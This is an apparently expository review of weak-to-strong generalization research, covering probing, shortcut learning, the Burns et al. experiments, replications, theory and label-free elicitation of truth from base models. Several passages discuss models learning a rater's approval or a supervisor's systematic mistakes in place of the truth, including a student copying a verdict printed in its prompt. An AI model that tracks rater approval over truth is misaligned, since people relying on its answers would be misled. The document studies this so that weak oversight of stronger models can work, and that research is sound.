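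The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels and fitted a probe to correct labels. The probe reached 78%, which closes 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%, and it did better than the weakly fine-tuned model's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers more linearly readable, even when the model's own output was wrong. Burns and colleagues connected this with earlier work on misleading cues, in which models trained on biased labels gave very biased outputs but still had strong linear representations of the intended concept. They suggested first fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then extracting it with a probe.

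That method's 78% depended on fitting the probe to correct labels, which developers would not have for questions they cannot check themselves. A probe fitted to weak labels in the second step could again learn the supervisor's mistakes.

The result also complicates any attempt to measure salience once, before training. Fine-tuning changed how readable the intended concept was, so a measurement on the base model may be out of date partway through. The rise from 72% to 78% doesn't show whether truth became more readable relative to the weak supervisor's mistakes. Testing that would require a matching pair of probes for the mistakes, which may have become more readable by just as much.

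### Training on labels that fit two rules

A better test of salience is to measure how salient two features are to a model, train the model on labels that both features predict, and then give it cases where the features predict different labels. Researchers ran several experiments of this kind between 2020 and 2023, mostly with simple features and models that are now old.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images that varied in shape, texture and color. They first fitted linear probes to the upper layers of two standard, untrained image networks. Color was easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained the networks on images in which two features always went together. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. After training, color was still easier to read than shape in networks trained on that pair,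 and shape was still easier to read than texture in networks trained on shape and texture. The less readable feature in a pair sometimes became harder to read than before training, even though it predicted every label.

The untrained networks thus gave the right order. The test was not demanding, since it involved only two pairs of features and again used readability to measure what each network had learned.

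In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen looked at the network's answers and made the features unequally reliable. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. The first half contained an easy feature, which a single weighted sum could extract, and the second half contained a hard one, which required a nonlinear computation. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's agreement varied from 50% to 100%. The network already preferred the easy feature when it agreed 80% of the time, so ease of learning outweighed a disadvantage of ten percentage points in reliability.

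The salience explanation requires a preference for easy features if a model is to learn truth rather than a rater's rule that fits the labels better. The same preference would make a model learn rater approval from nearly flawless labels if approval were the easier concept.

### Making a feature easier to use

A correlation between how readable a feature is and how well a model learns it doesn't show that one causes the other. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore varied a feature's ease of use, which they call "availability", separately from how well it predicted the labels. In most of their artificial datasets, they raised availability by scaling up the feature's contribution to the input. A "core" feature predicted 90% of the labels, and a "shortcut" feature predicted 90% or fewer.

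When two features were equally predictive, nonlinear networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification of that feature, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. In one setting, the shortcut feature predicted 85% of the labels and had 64 times the core feature's scale, and networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. This excess reliance grew as the researchers added layers.

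Linear models showed relatively little of this bias. That fits the previous section's linear example, where the scales affected how long truth stayed ahead, but affected where training ended only if truth and approval agreed on every training case. In networks with nonlinear layers, the bias remained after training, so a head start may last longer in a real model than the linear example suggests.

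Hermann and colleagues also analyze mathematically a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. In their approximation, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *aμ*, where *a* is the feature's scale and *μ* is how far its average in each class lies from the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. A feature that predicts 90% of labels has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that predicts 85% has a *μ* of 1.04. The network should therefore become more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature's scale is more than about 1.24 times as large. But the derivation assumes very little spread within each class, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative. The result gives the direction of the bias in this idealized network but little information about its size.

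The pattern also appeared with pictures. The researchers trained ResNet-18, an image network, on images containing a circle and a square whose colors both predicted the label. When the shortcut shape was four times as large as the other, the network relied on its color even when that color was the less reliable predictor. In photographs of birds, the network relied on the background more than the background's reliability justified. Removing patches of the background or draining its color improved recognition of birds against unusual backgrounds. Networks pretrained on a large image collection behaved similarly.

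These experiments give causal evidence that ease of use affects which feature a network learns, but they varied ease of use by changing the images or the input numbers. In the salience hypothesis, the input stays the same, and pretraining makes one reading of it more prominent than another. Experiments on language models come closer to this case.

### Representing a feature long before preferring it

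In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined how pretraining changes a model's preferences. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, with three versions each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, whose pretraining data they estimated at 30 billion words.

Each test paired one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features, giving 20 tasks. In one task, the grammatical rule was that the main verb ended in "-ing", and the surface rule was that "the" came before "a". Every training sentence fit both rules or neither. Each test sentence fit exactly one rule, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned. Warstadt and colleagues scored models from +1 for always following the grammatical rule to −1 for always following the surface rule. They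 built the test sentences from different templates than the training sentences, so that a model could not succeed by recognizing a template.

They also trained each model on the features one at a time, with labels that fit only one rule. Most models did almost perfectly on these controls, even after little pretraining, but models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the grammatical features. When the labels were ambiguous, however, all 12 models pretrained on less data than the public model leaned clearly towards the surface rules. Only the public model showed a consistent preference for the grammatical rules, and it still often chose the surface rule.

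To compare models that all preferred the surface rule, the researchers replaced a small fraction of the training examples with ones that contradicted it. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule when that fraction was between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. Models pretrained on 1 million words never completed the switch. More pretraining therefore kept reducing the contradicting evidence needed, long after the models could represent the features.

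This is the clearest evidence that a model can represent a concept without preferring it. Testing only whether the billion-word models could learn each rule would have produced nearly perfect scores and no basis for predicting their preference for surface rules. A finer measure, such as how quickly the models learned each rule, might have predicted it better. A model can learn one feature much sooner than another even if it scores perfectly on both after thousands of examples, as with the two description lengths above.

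The results also depended on which rules were paired. Most models used grammar rather than sentence length even when no training examples contradicted the length rule, but they strongly favored capitalization rules over grammar. The public model usually used grammar rather than the presence of the word "the", even though that word matched the labels perfectly. A general bias toward simple rules does not explain all of these results.

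The models differed in more than the amount of text. Warstadt and colleagues allowed smaller networks where there was less text, to prevent overfitting, and the public model was the largest and had learned from a wider range of sources. No model fell between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training text, so the point at which the preference changed is uncertain. The researchers expected that models would need even more data to represent and prefer more abstract features that combine grammar, meaning and world knowledge. Truth is presumably such a feature, though current models also learn from far more text.

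### Predicting the preference in advance

Lovering and colleagues tried to predict which feature a model would use. They measured each feature's "extractability" by description length, where fewer bits mean easier extraction. They then compared the intended feature with a "spurious" one, which usually accompanies it in training but doesn't determine the label.

The first experiment used a small network trained from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network ignored the spurious feature once 0.1% of its training examples contradicted it. When the intended rule was that the first and last numbers match, the network failed to learn it even when a large share of examples contradicted the spurious rule. The description length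 of the matching rule was about 398,000 bits, roughly twice what it would take to send the 200,000 labels without a classifier. It can be this high because a classifier that has overfitted to a few examples can predict worse than chance.

For language models, Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets around three grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between subject and verb. The spurious features included sentence length and the presence of particular words. They recorded how many examples contradicting the spurious feature a model needed before it followed the grammatical rule almost perfectly, and compared this number with the ratio of the two description lengths. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a model always needed fewer contradicting examples when the grammatical rule was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa,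 −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the grammatical rule was easier to extract than the spurious feature, T5 tended to learn it without any contradicting examples.

In BERT and RoBERTa, the difficulty of extracting the spurious feature predicted the evidence needed better than the difficulty of extracting the grammatical feature did. The spurious feature's description length alone had a correlation of −0.71 with the evidence needed in BERT and −0.73 in RoBERTa, compared with 0.44 and 0.14 for the grammatical feature's. The previous section's linear example also gave the competing concept at least as much weight as the intended one. But the grammatical features came from just three phenomena and may have varied too little to show a strong correlation, and in T5 the grammatical feature was the better predictor.

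These results make relative description length the best-supported predictor among the measures described here. However, Lovering and colleagues let all the model's weights change when they computed description lengths, so their measure reflects how quickly the model learns a feature by fine-tuning rather than how prominent the feature is in its frozen activations. The prediction isn't circular, because they measured each feature with labels that isolated it, while the outcome came from training on both features together. But it still uses one kind of learning to predict another, so Lovering and colleagues did not claim that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They proposed testing this by changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning.

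They also used the result to say that a model represents a feature well enough to matter when the feature is as available to it as the surface features of the text. Decoding the feature more accurately than by chance is too weak a standard. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) likewise treats probing as a way to measure what a model is inclined to learn. Research on social bias provides some evidence outside grammar. According to *MultiContrievers*, earlier research found that how easily gender can be extracted from a language model predicts the model's gender bias in resolving pronouns and classifying biographies.

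A comparable test for truth and rater approval would need enough statements on which the two differ, with reliable labels for both. Popular misconceptions could supply them. Nobody has truth labels for the harder questions on which developers want to use weak supervision, so researchers would have to use extractability on misconceptions as a proxy for extractability on those questions.

### When the training signal is a reward

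Developers often train assistants on rewards instead of labels. Cruz, Pona and colleagues repeated the extractability test in that setting in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). GPT-2 received the start of a film review and wrote a continuation. A separate model then scored how positive the text was. GPT-2 received a high reward for positive text if the intended feature was present and for negative text if it was absent. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

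The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the more reward the model earned on prompts where the two disagreed. In three of the tasks, relatively easier features also needed fewer contradicting examples. These had to make up 1% of the training data for a feature that distinguished "film" from "movie", 5% for the rating, and 50% for a feature based on counting spaces.

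There were exceptions when the intended feature appeared without the spurious one, a combination absent from training. More contradicting examples helped in the rating task, but mostly not in the others. In the space-counting task, a large share of contradicting examples made the model worse on prompts that contained both features. Cruz and colleagues suspected that it had learned to write negative text every time. They also excluded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature, so the reported relationship holds only for runs that passed this check. The reward always followed the intended feature, whereas a human rater would sometimes reward the spurious one.

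## Why do models trained on weak labels outperform their supervisors?

Burns and colleagues had no models more capable than people to test, so they used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors. Their largest model took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as their smallest.

### Three models and one ratio

The researchers trained three models for each task. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and recorded its predictions on examples it had not trained on. In the language tasks, these weak labels were probabilities, such as 0.8 for "correct". They then fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on the weak labels, and another copy of the large model on correct labels. They treated the score of this second copy, the strong ceiling, as a measure of everything the large model knew about the task.

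The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 85%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 25 points, so its PGR is 40%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero, and one that did worse would have a negative PGR.

The ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the ceiling in this example were 62%, each point of student accuracy would change PGR by 50 points. A student could also exceed the ceiling, because fine-tuning on correct labels may not draw out everything a model knows.

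Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, which a developer supervising a superhuman model could not do. They held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks to limit the risk of tuning the methods to the test.

### Language tasks, chess puzzles and reward models

The 22 language datasets covered topics including ethics, common sense, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was far smaller. PGR rose with the size of both models and was often above 50% for the largest students.

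On chess puzzles, the model read the moves of a game and had to give the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Some large students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same base model without fine-tuning, so the weak labels had made existing knowledge harder to use. Results improved when the researchers trained a slightly larger model on the weak labels, used its predictions to train a larger one, and repeated this until they reached the largest. The same procedure brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modeling.

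Results were worst for reward models, which predict which of two responses people will prefer. The researchers used comparisons that OpenAI had collected for training ChatGPT. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when student and supervisor were close in size.

The salience hypothesis may explain the difference. Sentiment and entailment are common enough in text that a base model may well represent them prominently, while the preferences of one company's raters may be less distinct. But nobody measured salience in advance here, and Burns and colleagues listed the difference between language tasks and reward models among their open questions. In the reward-model task, the correct labels were themselves people's preferences, so rater approval was the intended concept and not a rival to it. The large models may not have represented those preferences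 prominently, or the small supervisors' mistakes may have been easy to learn, and the accuracy scores are consistent with both explanations.

### Training the student to trust its own answers

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the student rely less on its supervisor. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the student's probability for each example towards the weak label. Their auxiliary confidence loss moves it towards a mixture:

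target = (1 − *α*)*w* + *αs*.

Here *w* is the supervisor's probability that the answer is "yes", and *s* is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. Over the first fifth of training, the weight *α* rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.9 to the false claim that a goldfish forgets everything within seconds, while a large student gives it 0.3. Ordinary training would pull the student up towards 0.9. If the student's answer is instead rounded to 0 and given a weight *α* of 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so the student becomes more confident that the claim is false. If the student had started at 0.7 and its answer had been rounded to 1, the target would be 0.975, and the student would become more confident in the false claim than its supervisor was.

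For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student recovered almost the whole gap on many datasets. Smaller students did slightly worse with this loss than with ordinary training, and it could also hurt performance on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

The researchers set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited their data because they had prepared it with equal numbers of both answers. This balancing made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few. A developer whose data was unbalanced would have to estimate the proportion of "yes" answers from the weak labels.

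We would expect the large improvement if the student favors the truth early in training and later follows its supervisor. But the loss only reinforces whichever answer the student already favors. In the linear example with truth and approval as two features, the loss would preserve truth's lead if truth were ahead when *α* started to grow, but it would strengthen approval if approval had led from the first step. So the loss's success on these tasks is evidence that the large students favored correct answers when *α* started to grow, but it doesn't show why they did.

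### How much do students copy?

The students did learn some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of its first pass through the training data. The student had seen no example more than once by then, so it was learning general patterns in its supervisor's errors, not memorizing individual labels through repetition. When the gap was small, accuracy usually kept rising.

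To estimate how much performance was lost, Burns and colleagues found the point in training where each student was most accurate on correct labels. On language tasks, stopping there gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was best. On reward modeling, the gain was about 5 points. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. On language tasks with a wide gap between supervisor and student, the confidence loss reduced the advantage of perfect stopping over stopping on weak labels from 15 points with ordinary training to about 5.

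Agreement between the two models is another measure of copying. Suppose the supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the student gives the same answer on 80. At most 70 of those agreements can be on questions the supervisor got right, so the student must share at least 10 mistakes. It might agree on 66 of the supervisor's correct answers and 14 of its 30 mistakes. If it answers the 16 other questions the supervisor missed correctly, it gets 82 right, 12 more than its supervisor, despite copying nearly half of the mistakes. In the experiments, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so students imitated some of their supervisors' errors while outperforming them.

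Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since larger models have more capacity to imitate and were trained to do so. They suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. This would compete with the salience explanation, because the student could then do well without any special bias toward the truth.

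On the language tasks, however, this finding cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Every question had only two possible answers, so a student that disagreed with a mistaken supervisor was automatically right. Saying that larger students agree less with their supervisors' mistakes is therefore the same as saying that they are more accurate on the questions their supervisors got wrong. Either a prominent concept of truth or mistakes that are hard to learn would produce this result.

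Chess is more informative because a move can be wrong in many ways. Larger students again agreed with their supervisors less, but with the smallest supervisors, their accuracy at finding the best move barely changed. This is more consistent with larger students having difficulty copying their supervisors than with a growing preference for correct answers, but chess differs from the language tasks in too many ways to settle the question there.

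### Changing the mistakes and keeping the accuracy

Burns and colleagues tested the role of mistakes more directly by making artificial supervisors. In one experiment, the supervisors and students were linear probes on a model's activations for SciQ, a set of science questions. A supervisor could use only the first *k* numbers in each activation, while its student could use all of them, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly by giving the remaining numbers a weight of zero. The student was barely more accurate than its supervisor. It also agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, so it shared many of the supervisor's mistakes.

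The researchers then took correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were only as accurate as the earlier supervisors'. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

Models trained on weak labels outperform their supervisors essentially because they average out the errors in the labels. If a learner treats 25 similar questions alike and each label has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of the labels will be wrong less than 2% of the time. The learner needs a way to recognize which questions are alike, and pretraining may supply it. But averaging works for any property that the learner can represent and the labels usually match, whether or not that property is salient.

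A third version combined both kinds of error. The supervisor used 300 numbers from each activation, and the researchers randomly flipped some of its labels. The student was roughly as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Only the mistakes changed. The activations and the intended concept stayed the same, so truth was equally prominent whether or not the student improved. This counts against any version of the hypothesis that says a prominent intended concept is enough for improvement. It fits the relative version, because a systematic mistake that the student can easily express acts as a readily available competing concept.

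Experiments with fine-tuned language models gave similar results. For each dataset, the researchers made several sets of labels with the same error rate but with the errors in different places. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest prompts, on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least sure, or on those where it was confidently correct. PGR varied widely between these sets. With random errors, the student often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, it learned them much faster than it learned a real supervisor's mistakes. Prompt length is easy for a language model to detect, and a rule such as "answer correctly unless the prompt is long" requires little more than the correct answer and the prompt's length.

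In the most extreme test, the researchers ended each prompt with a sentence giving the supervisor's judgment of whether the answer was correct, so the student could match the weak labels by copying them from the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, although the loss still helped on several tasks.

The base model was the same, so any knowledge it had about the questions was still there. But repeating the supervisor's verdict, which was printed in the prompt, fitted the labels perfectly and had become easier to learn than the truth. The test shows that generalization can vanish without any loss of knowledge. It does not show how badly models trained by a human supervisor would do, because a printed verdict is a far stronger cue than a base model's own prediction of what a rater might say.

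### Had the models already seen the tasks?

Another explanation is that the student's pretraining data already included these tasks, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. They considered it highly likely that questions like those in SciQ appeared in that data in some form, with correct answers written by people. If the student learned such answers during pretraining, the weak labels only have to indicate that the task is to give them.

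Leakage does not contradict the salience hypothesis, since human answers in the pretraining data could be what made the correct answer prominent. But it would change what we can conclude from the experiments about future models. A model could not recall human answers to questions that no person has answered, so its knowledge might be harder to elicit.

Exposure during pretraining does not guarantee good results on its own. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with small supervisors, even though the pretraining data included many games by competent players (rated 1800 or higher). Those games recorded the moves people played, which were not necessarily the best ones.

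To remove leakage, the researchers turned to images. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier. The students were linear probes on the activations of two DINO networks, which had been trained on images without category labels. The researchers used AlexNet's predictions on 40,000 images as weak labels and tested the students on another 10,000.

| Model used for the student | Ceiling accuracy | Accuracy after AlexNet's labels | PGR |
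|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 41.5% |

AlexNet itself scored 56.6%, so both students outperformed it. Labeled examples in pretraining are therefore not necessary for the effect. The result also fits the claim that the labels point to a distinction the model has already made, since a linear probe can only combine what is in the activations. (The larger network had the lower PGR despite the greater improvement, because its ceiling was so much higher.)

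It doesn't rule out mistakes that are hard to copy, because DINO had no reason to represent what AlexNet would say about a picture.

### EleutherAI's replication and later tests

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The team measured how reliably each model ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Four of the 25 datasets were too easy to be useful, because supervisor, student and ceiling all had nearly perfect scores. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 others. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's models or on supervisor and student coming from the same family.

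The results for the confidence loss were weaker. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two standard tests of whether the average or typical effect was positive gave *p*-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is weak evidence. This is compatible with the original experiment, where EleutherAI found that the loss had made little difference in the range where it estimated its own two models would fall, assuming GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters.

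EleutherAI's other experiments are a more direct problem for the salience hypothesis. If the intended concept is prominent in the activations, a simple method that relies heavily on prominent features should do well. The team tried two such methods, both fitted to the weak labels. One classified each example by the labels of the 50 examples with the most similar activations. The other was a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, which favors features that vary strongly across the activations.

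The researchers used each method in three ways: to answer test questions, to remove the training labels it disagreed with most, and to supply new labels for the student. All three did poorly compared with ordinary training on the weak labels, though the probes occasionally did better on particular datasets. Making the methods rely more heavily on prominent features didn't consistently help. On most datasets, performance fell steadily as the number of neighbors rose above 50.

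One possible reason is that activations may be close because the questions share a topic or format, in which case the nearest neighbors are little help in predicting the correct answer. The intended concept would then be easy to learn by fine-tuning even though it accounts for little of the variation between activations. Different measures of salience would rank the concepts differently, as in the previous section's example of truth and formal wording, and the hypothesis would remain plausible only for measures closer to fine-tuning.

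But the negative result may also reflect EleutherAI's choice of probes. Burns and colleagues also ran weak-to-strong experiments with linear probes as both supervisor and student, and found the same general pattern as with fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues also found gains with linear readouts as students. EleutherAI suggested that all its modifications may have failed because ordinary weak training already elicits nearly all of the strong model's knowledge about these tasks.

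Later tests found the effect on other tasks, mostly with students of similar size. Yao and colleagues found gains in later stages of pretraining on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, the kind of task on which the 2023 experiment had produced poor results. Probe accuracy predicted those gains better than the model's loss on held-out text, the usual measure of pretraining progress.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) moved from single answers to interactive tasks. Llama3-8B learned from weaker models' attempts, including failed ones, and recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a model that had learned from expert attempts. In one setting on the ScienceWorld task, the weakly trained model outperformed the expert-trained one, so the expert-trained model's performance is not always an upper limit.

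*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) tested a modified training method, so its results are weaker evidence about plain fine-tuning. Improvements were larger when the supervisor and student were close in size, such as when one 7-billion-parameter model supervised another. The chess results had shown a similar advantage for small gaps. Larger students also gained more.

As of 2026, the finding that students can outperform their weak supervisors is well replicated in open models of up to about eight billion parameters. The larger claim, that students can recover most of a very large gap, still depends mainly on the 2023 experiments with unreleased models. The replications tested much smaller gaps, and none used human supervisors whose mistakes were described in the student's pretraining data.

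### What the theorems leave out

Mathematical accounts of weak supervision can identify sufficient conditions for a student to outperform its supervisor. For the salience hypothesis, it matters whether those conditions allow the student to represent a salient competing concept that matches the supervisor's mistakes.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) linked the student's gain to its misfit, the distance between its answers and the weak labels after training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes their result as applying to regression with squared loss. Treat the supervisor's labels, the student's answers and the correct answers as points, and let the squared distance between two points be their average squared difference. Suppose the rules available to the student form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two available rules is also available, and that this set contains the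 true rule. Training then moves the student to the available point nearest the weak labels.

At that point, the directions to the weak labels and to the truth must form an angle of at least 90 degrees. With a smaller angle, the student could get closer to the labels by moving towards the truth. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

In the earlier linear example, truth *T* and approval *A* are each +1 or −1, they disagree on 20% of statements, and the labels follow approval. If the student can use only truth, it predicts *uT*, and the best fit is *u* = 0.6. The supervisor's squared error is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the misfit is 0.64. The student's error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit, and the student classifies every statement correctly. If the student can also use approval, it fits the labels perfectly, so the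 misfit is zero and the guaranteed gain disappears.

The theorem therefore allows a competing concept but guarantees nothing if the student can use that concept to express all the supervisor's mistakes. The concept's salience makes no difference, because the theorem assumes that the student finds the best fit, however long this takes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* also describes a 2024 framework that requires the strong model to be unable to fit the weak model's mistakes. Both results are closer to the explanation that mistakes are hard to copy than to the claim that truth is salient.

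Xue and colleagues (2025) base their account on kernels built from the models' representations. A kernel measures how similar two examples are and so determines which patterns a learner picks up easily. The account therefore allows some features to be more prominent than others, including a feature that competes with the right one. But Awano and Suzuki class this work with analyses that take the quality of the student's features as given, so it cannot explain how pretraining or weak training made the right feature available.

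Theories of latent concepts come closer to the idea that weak labels only indicate which concepts to use. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) treats the problem as transfer learning. In a version described in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), the source data contain a mixture of concepts, and the target task has the same concepts in different proportions. Training on the weak labels gives a biased estimate of the target, even if the labels are refined first. The paper proposes using the weak labels only to identify the concepts and their proportions. An algorithm estimates what weak labels look like for each concept in the source data and finds the closest match in the target data. It then predicts using the better version of that concept learned from the source data.

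A pretrained model can contain several concepts, and one may be a rival to the intended concept. The difficulty is then matching the weak labels to the right one. If weak labels for truth look almost the same as weak labels for popular belief, the algorithm could select popular belief and then apply it very accurately.

Yao and colleagues include pretraining in their theorem. The inputs in their model vary most along one direction, representing the dominant concept found in pretraining, while the correct answer depends on a separate direction. If the student starts close enough to this second direction and the supervisor's bias is small enough, training on weak labels keeps the student near the truth. A student that starts in a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, because the task is deliberately hard to learn from scratch. The proof guarantees success only if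 the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, depending on which of the three kinds of network unit they checked is used. In simulations, starting points up to about 50 degrees away also worked.

This theorem assumes that the most prominent direction nearly coincides with the intended concept, which is much of what the salience hypothesis is supposed to establish. If a rival concept were more prominent and its direction pointed elsewhere, the condition would fail. The bound also limits how far the student ends up from the truth but doesn't show that the supervisor is any further away, so it doesn't by itself show that the student does better. In the longer simulations, the students with good starting points did outperform their supervisor, but their error then slowly rose back towards the supervisor's level.

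Awano and Suzuki model a strong network that has a separate group of units for each of several tasks, and a weak teacher that specializes in one of them, the target task. The other tasks may occupy more units than the target task, and their directions may overlap with the target's. In a simulation with two tasks, training on the teacher's outputs aligned the suitable target units with the right direction to about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, while the other task's units stayed aligned with their own direction at about 1.0. Ordinary supervised training on a broader range of inputs pulled the other task's units towards the target, erasing what they had encoded.

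However, the teacher's labels carry no information about these other concepts. The theorem also does not guarantee that the student will be more accurate than its teacher on the target task. The student surpasses its teacher in that it learns the task while keeping other abilities, which the specialized teacher never had. The proof therefore explains how weak labels could elicit a concept, but not how a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes.

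*From Linear to Nonlinear* shows that a theory of why students outperform weak supervisors doesn't need pretrained concepts. As Awano and Suzuki describe it, a linear network supervises a nonlinear one that starts with no knowledge from pretraining. In this setup, the student's advantage comes from the kinds of pattern its architecture can learn.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) develop a theory for cases where a misleading feature competes with the correct one. Their example is telling cows from camels when cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. The animal determines the correct label, and a picture is atypical if the background doesn't match the animal, as with a cow in a desert. The supervisor learns from one set of labeled pictures and then labels a new set for the student, and the share of atypical pictures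 may differ between the two sets. If the shares are equal, the student outperforms its supervisor once it has enough weak labels. If they differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student may fail to outperform its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels. Experiments on images with misleading backgrounds supported the theory.

The theorem's competing feature is still easier to handle than a human rater's beliefs might be. Liu and colleagues assume that the student represents the background at least as compactly as the supervisor does and separates it better from the animal. Both models could learn the task perfectly from enough correct labels, and the supervisor errs because it had too few. A rater who believes that people use only a tenth of their brains would keep marking that claim true however many examples the student received.

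## How much can be drawn out of a pretrained model with few labels or none?

A student model that outperforms its weak supervisor may have learned the intended concept from the supervisor's labels, since most of them are usually correct. Testing a base model without labels rules this out. If the model can still sort true answers from false ones, it must have done so using only its own concepts and the task description. This would be strong evidence that pretraining had made the concept prominent, as long as no information about the correct answers reached the model some other way.

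*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reported such successes with an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM). A base model labels a set of examples, and the algorithm keeps changing the labels to make them fit together better. The labeled examples are then used in a prompt or as fine-tuning data.

### Searching for labels that fit together

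ICM scores a set of labels partly by their mutual predictability, meaning how well the model can guess each label from all the others. The algorithm hides one label, shows the model every other example with its label, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is *P*(*D*), where *D* is the labeled set. Labels are also easy to predict if they are all "true", so ICM subtracts a count of contradictions, *I*(*D*), using simple rules such as "two different answers to a problem cannot both be true". The full score is

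*U*(*D*) = *αP*(*D*) − *I*(*D*),

where *α* sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50.

For example, the claims 7 + 5 = 12, 7 + 5 = 13, 9 + 4 = 13 and 9 + 4 = 14 can be labeled in 16 ways. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. With invented probabilities, four of these labelings might score as follows.

| Labels, in order | Probability of each label given the others | 50 × *P*(*D*) | *I*(*D*) | *U*(*D*) |
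|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, false, true, false | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.9 | −21.1 | 4 | −25.1 |
| false, true, false, true | 0.6 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| true, false, false, true | 0.3 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |

The correct labeling and its exact reverse are equally free of contradictions, so logical consistency alone can't determine which one ICM selects. ICM selects the correct one here because of pretraining, since a model trained on ordinary text should be more likely to label a correct sum true than false.

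Trying every combination of labels is feasible for four claims but not for 2,000, so ICM starts with a few random labels, often eight, and adds or revises one at a time. Suppose it starts with 9 + 4 = 14, wrongly labeled true, and then draws 9 + 4 = 13, which the model also labels true. Because these labels conflict, the algorithm compares the three ways to label the pair without contradiction and keeps the one with the highest score, probably the correct one. It always keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps it escape from a poor set of labels. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at the start, but only about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps.

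### Matching models trained on true labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on several tasks with Llama 3.1 base models. In GSM8K, the model judged proposed solutions to school math problems. In TruthfulQA, it judged answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. In a third task, it decided which of two blog posts a man had written. They also tried labels from GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

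| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | With GPT-4o's labels | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
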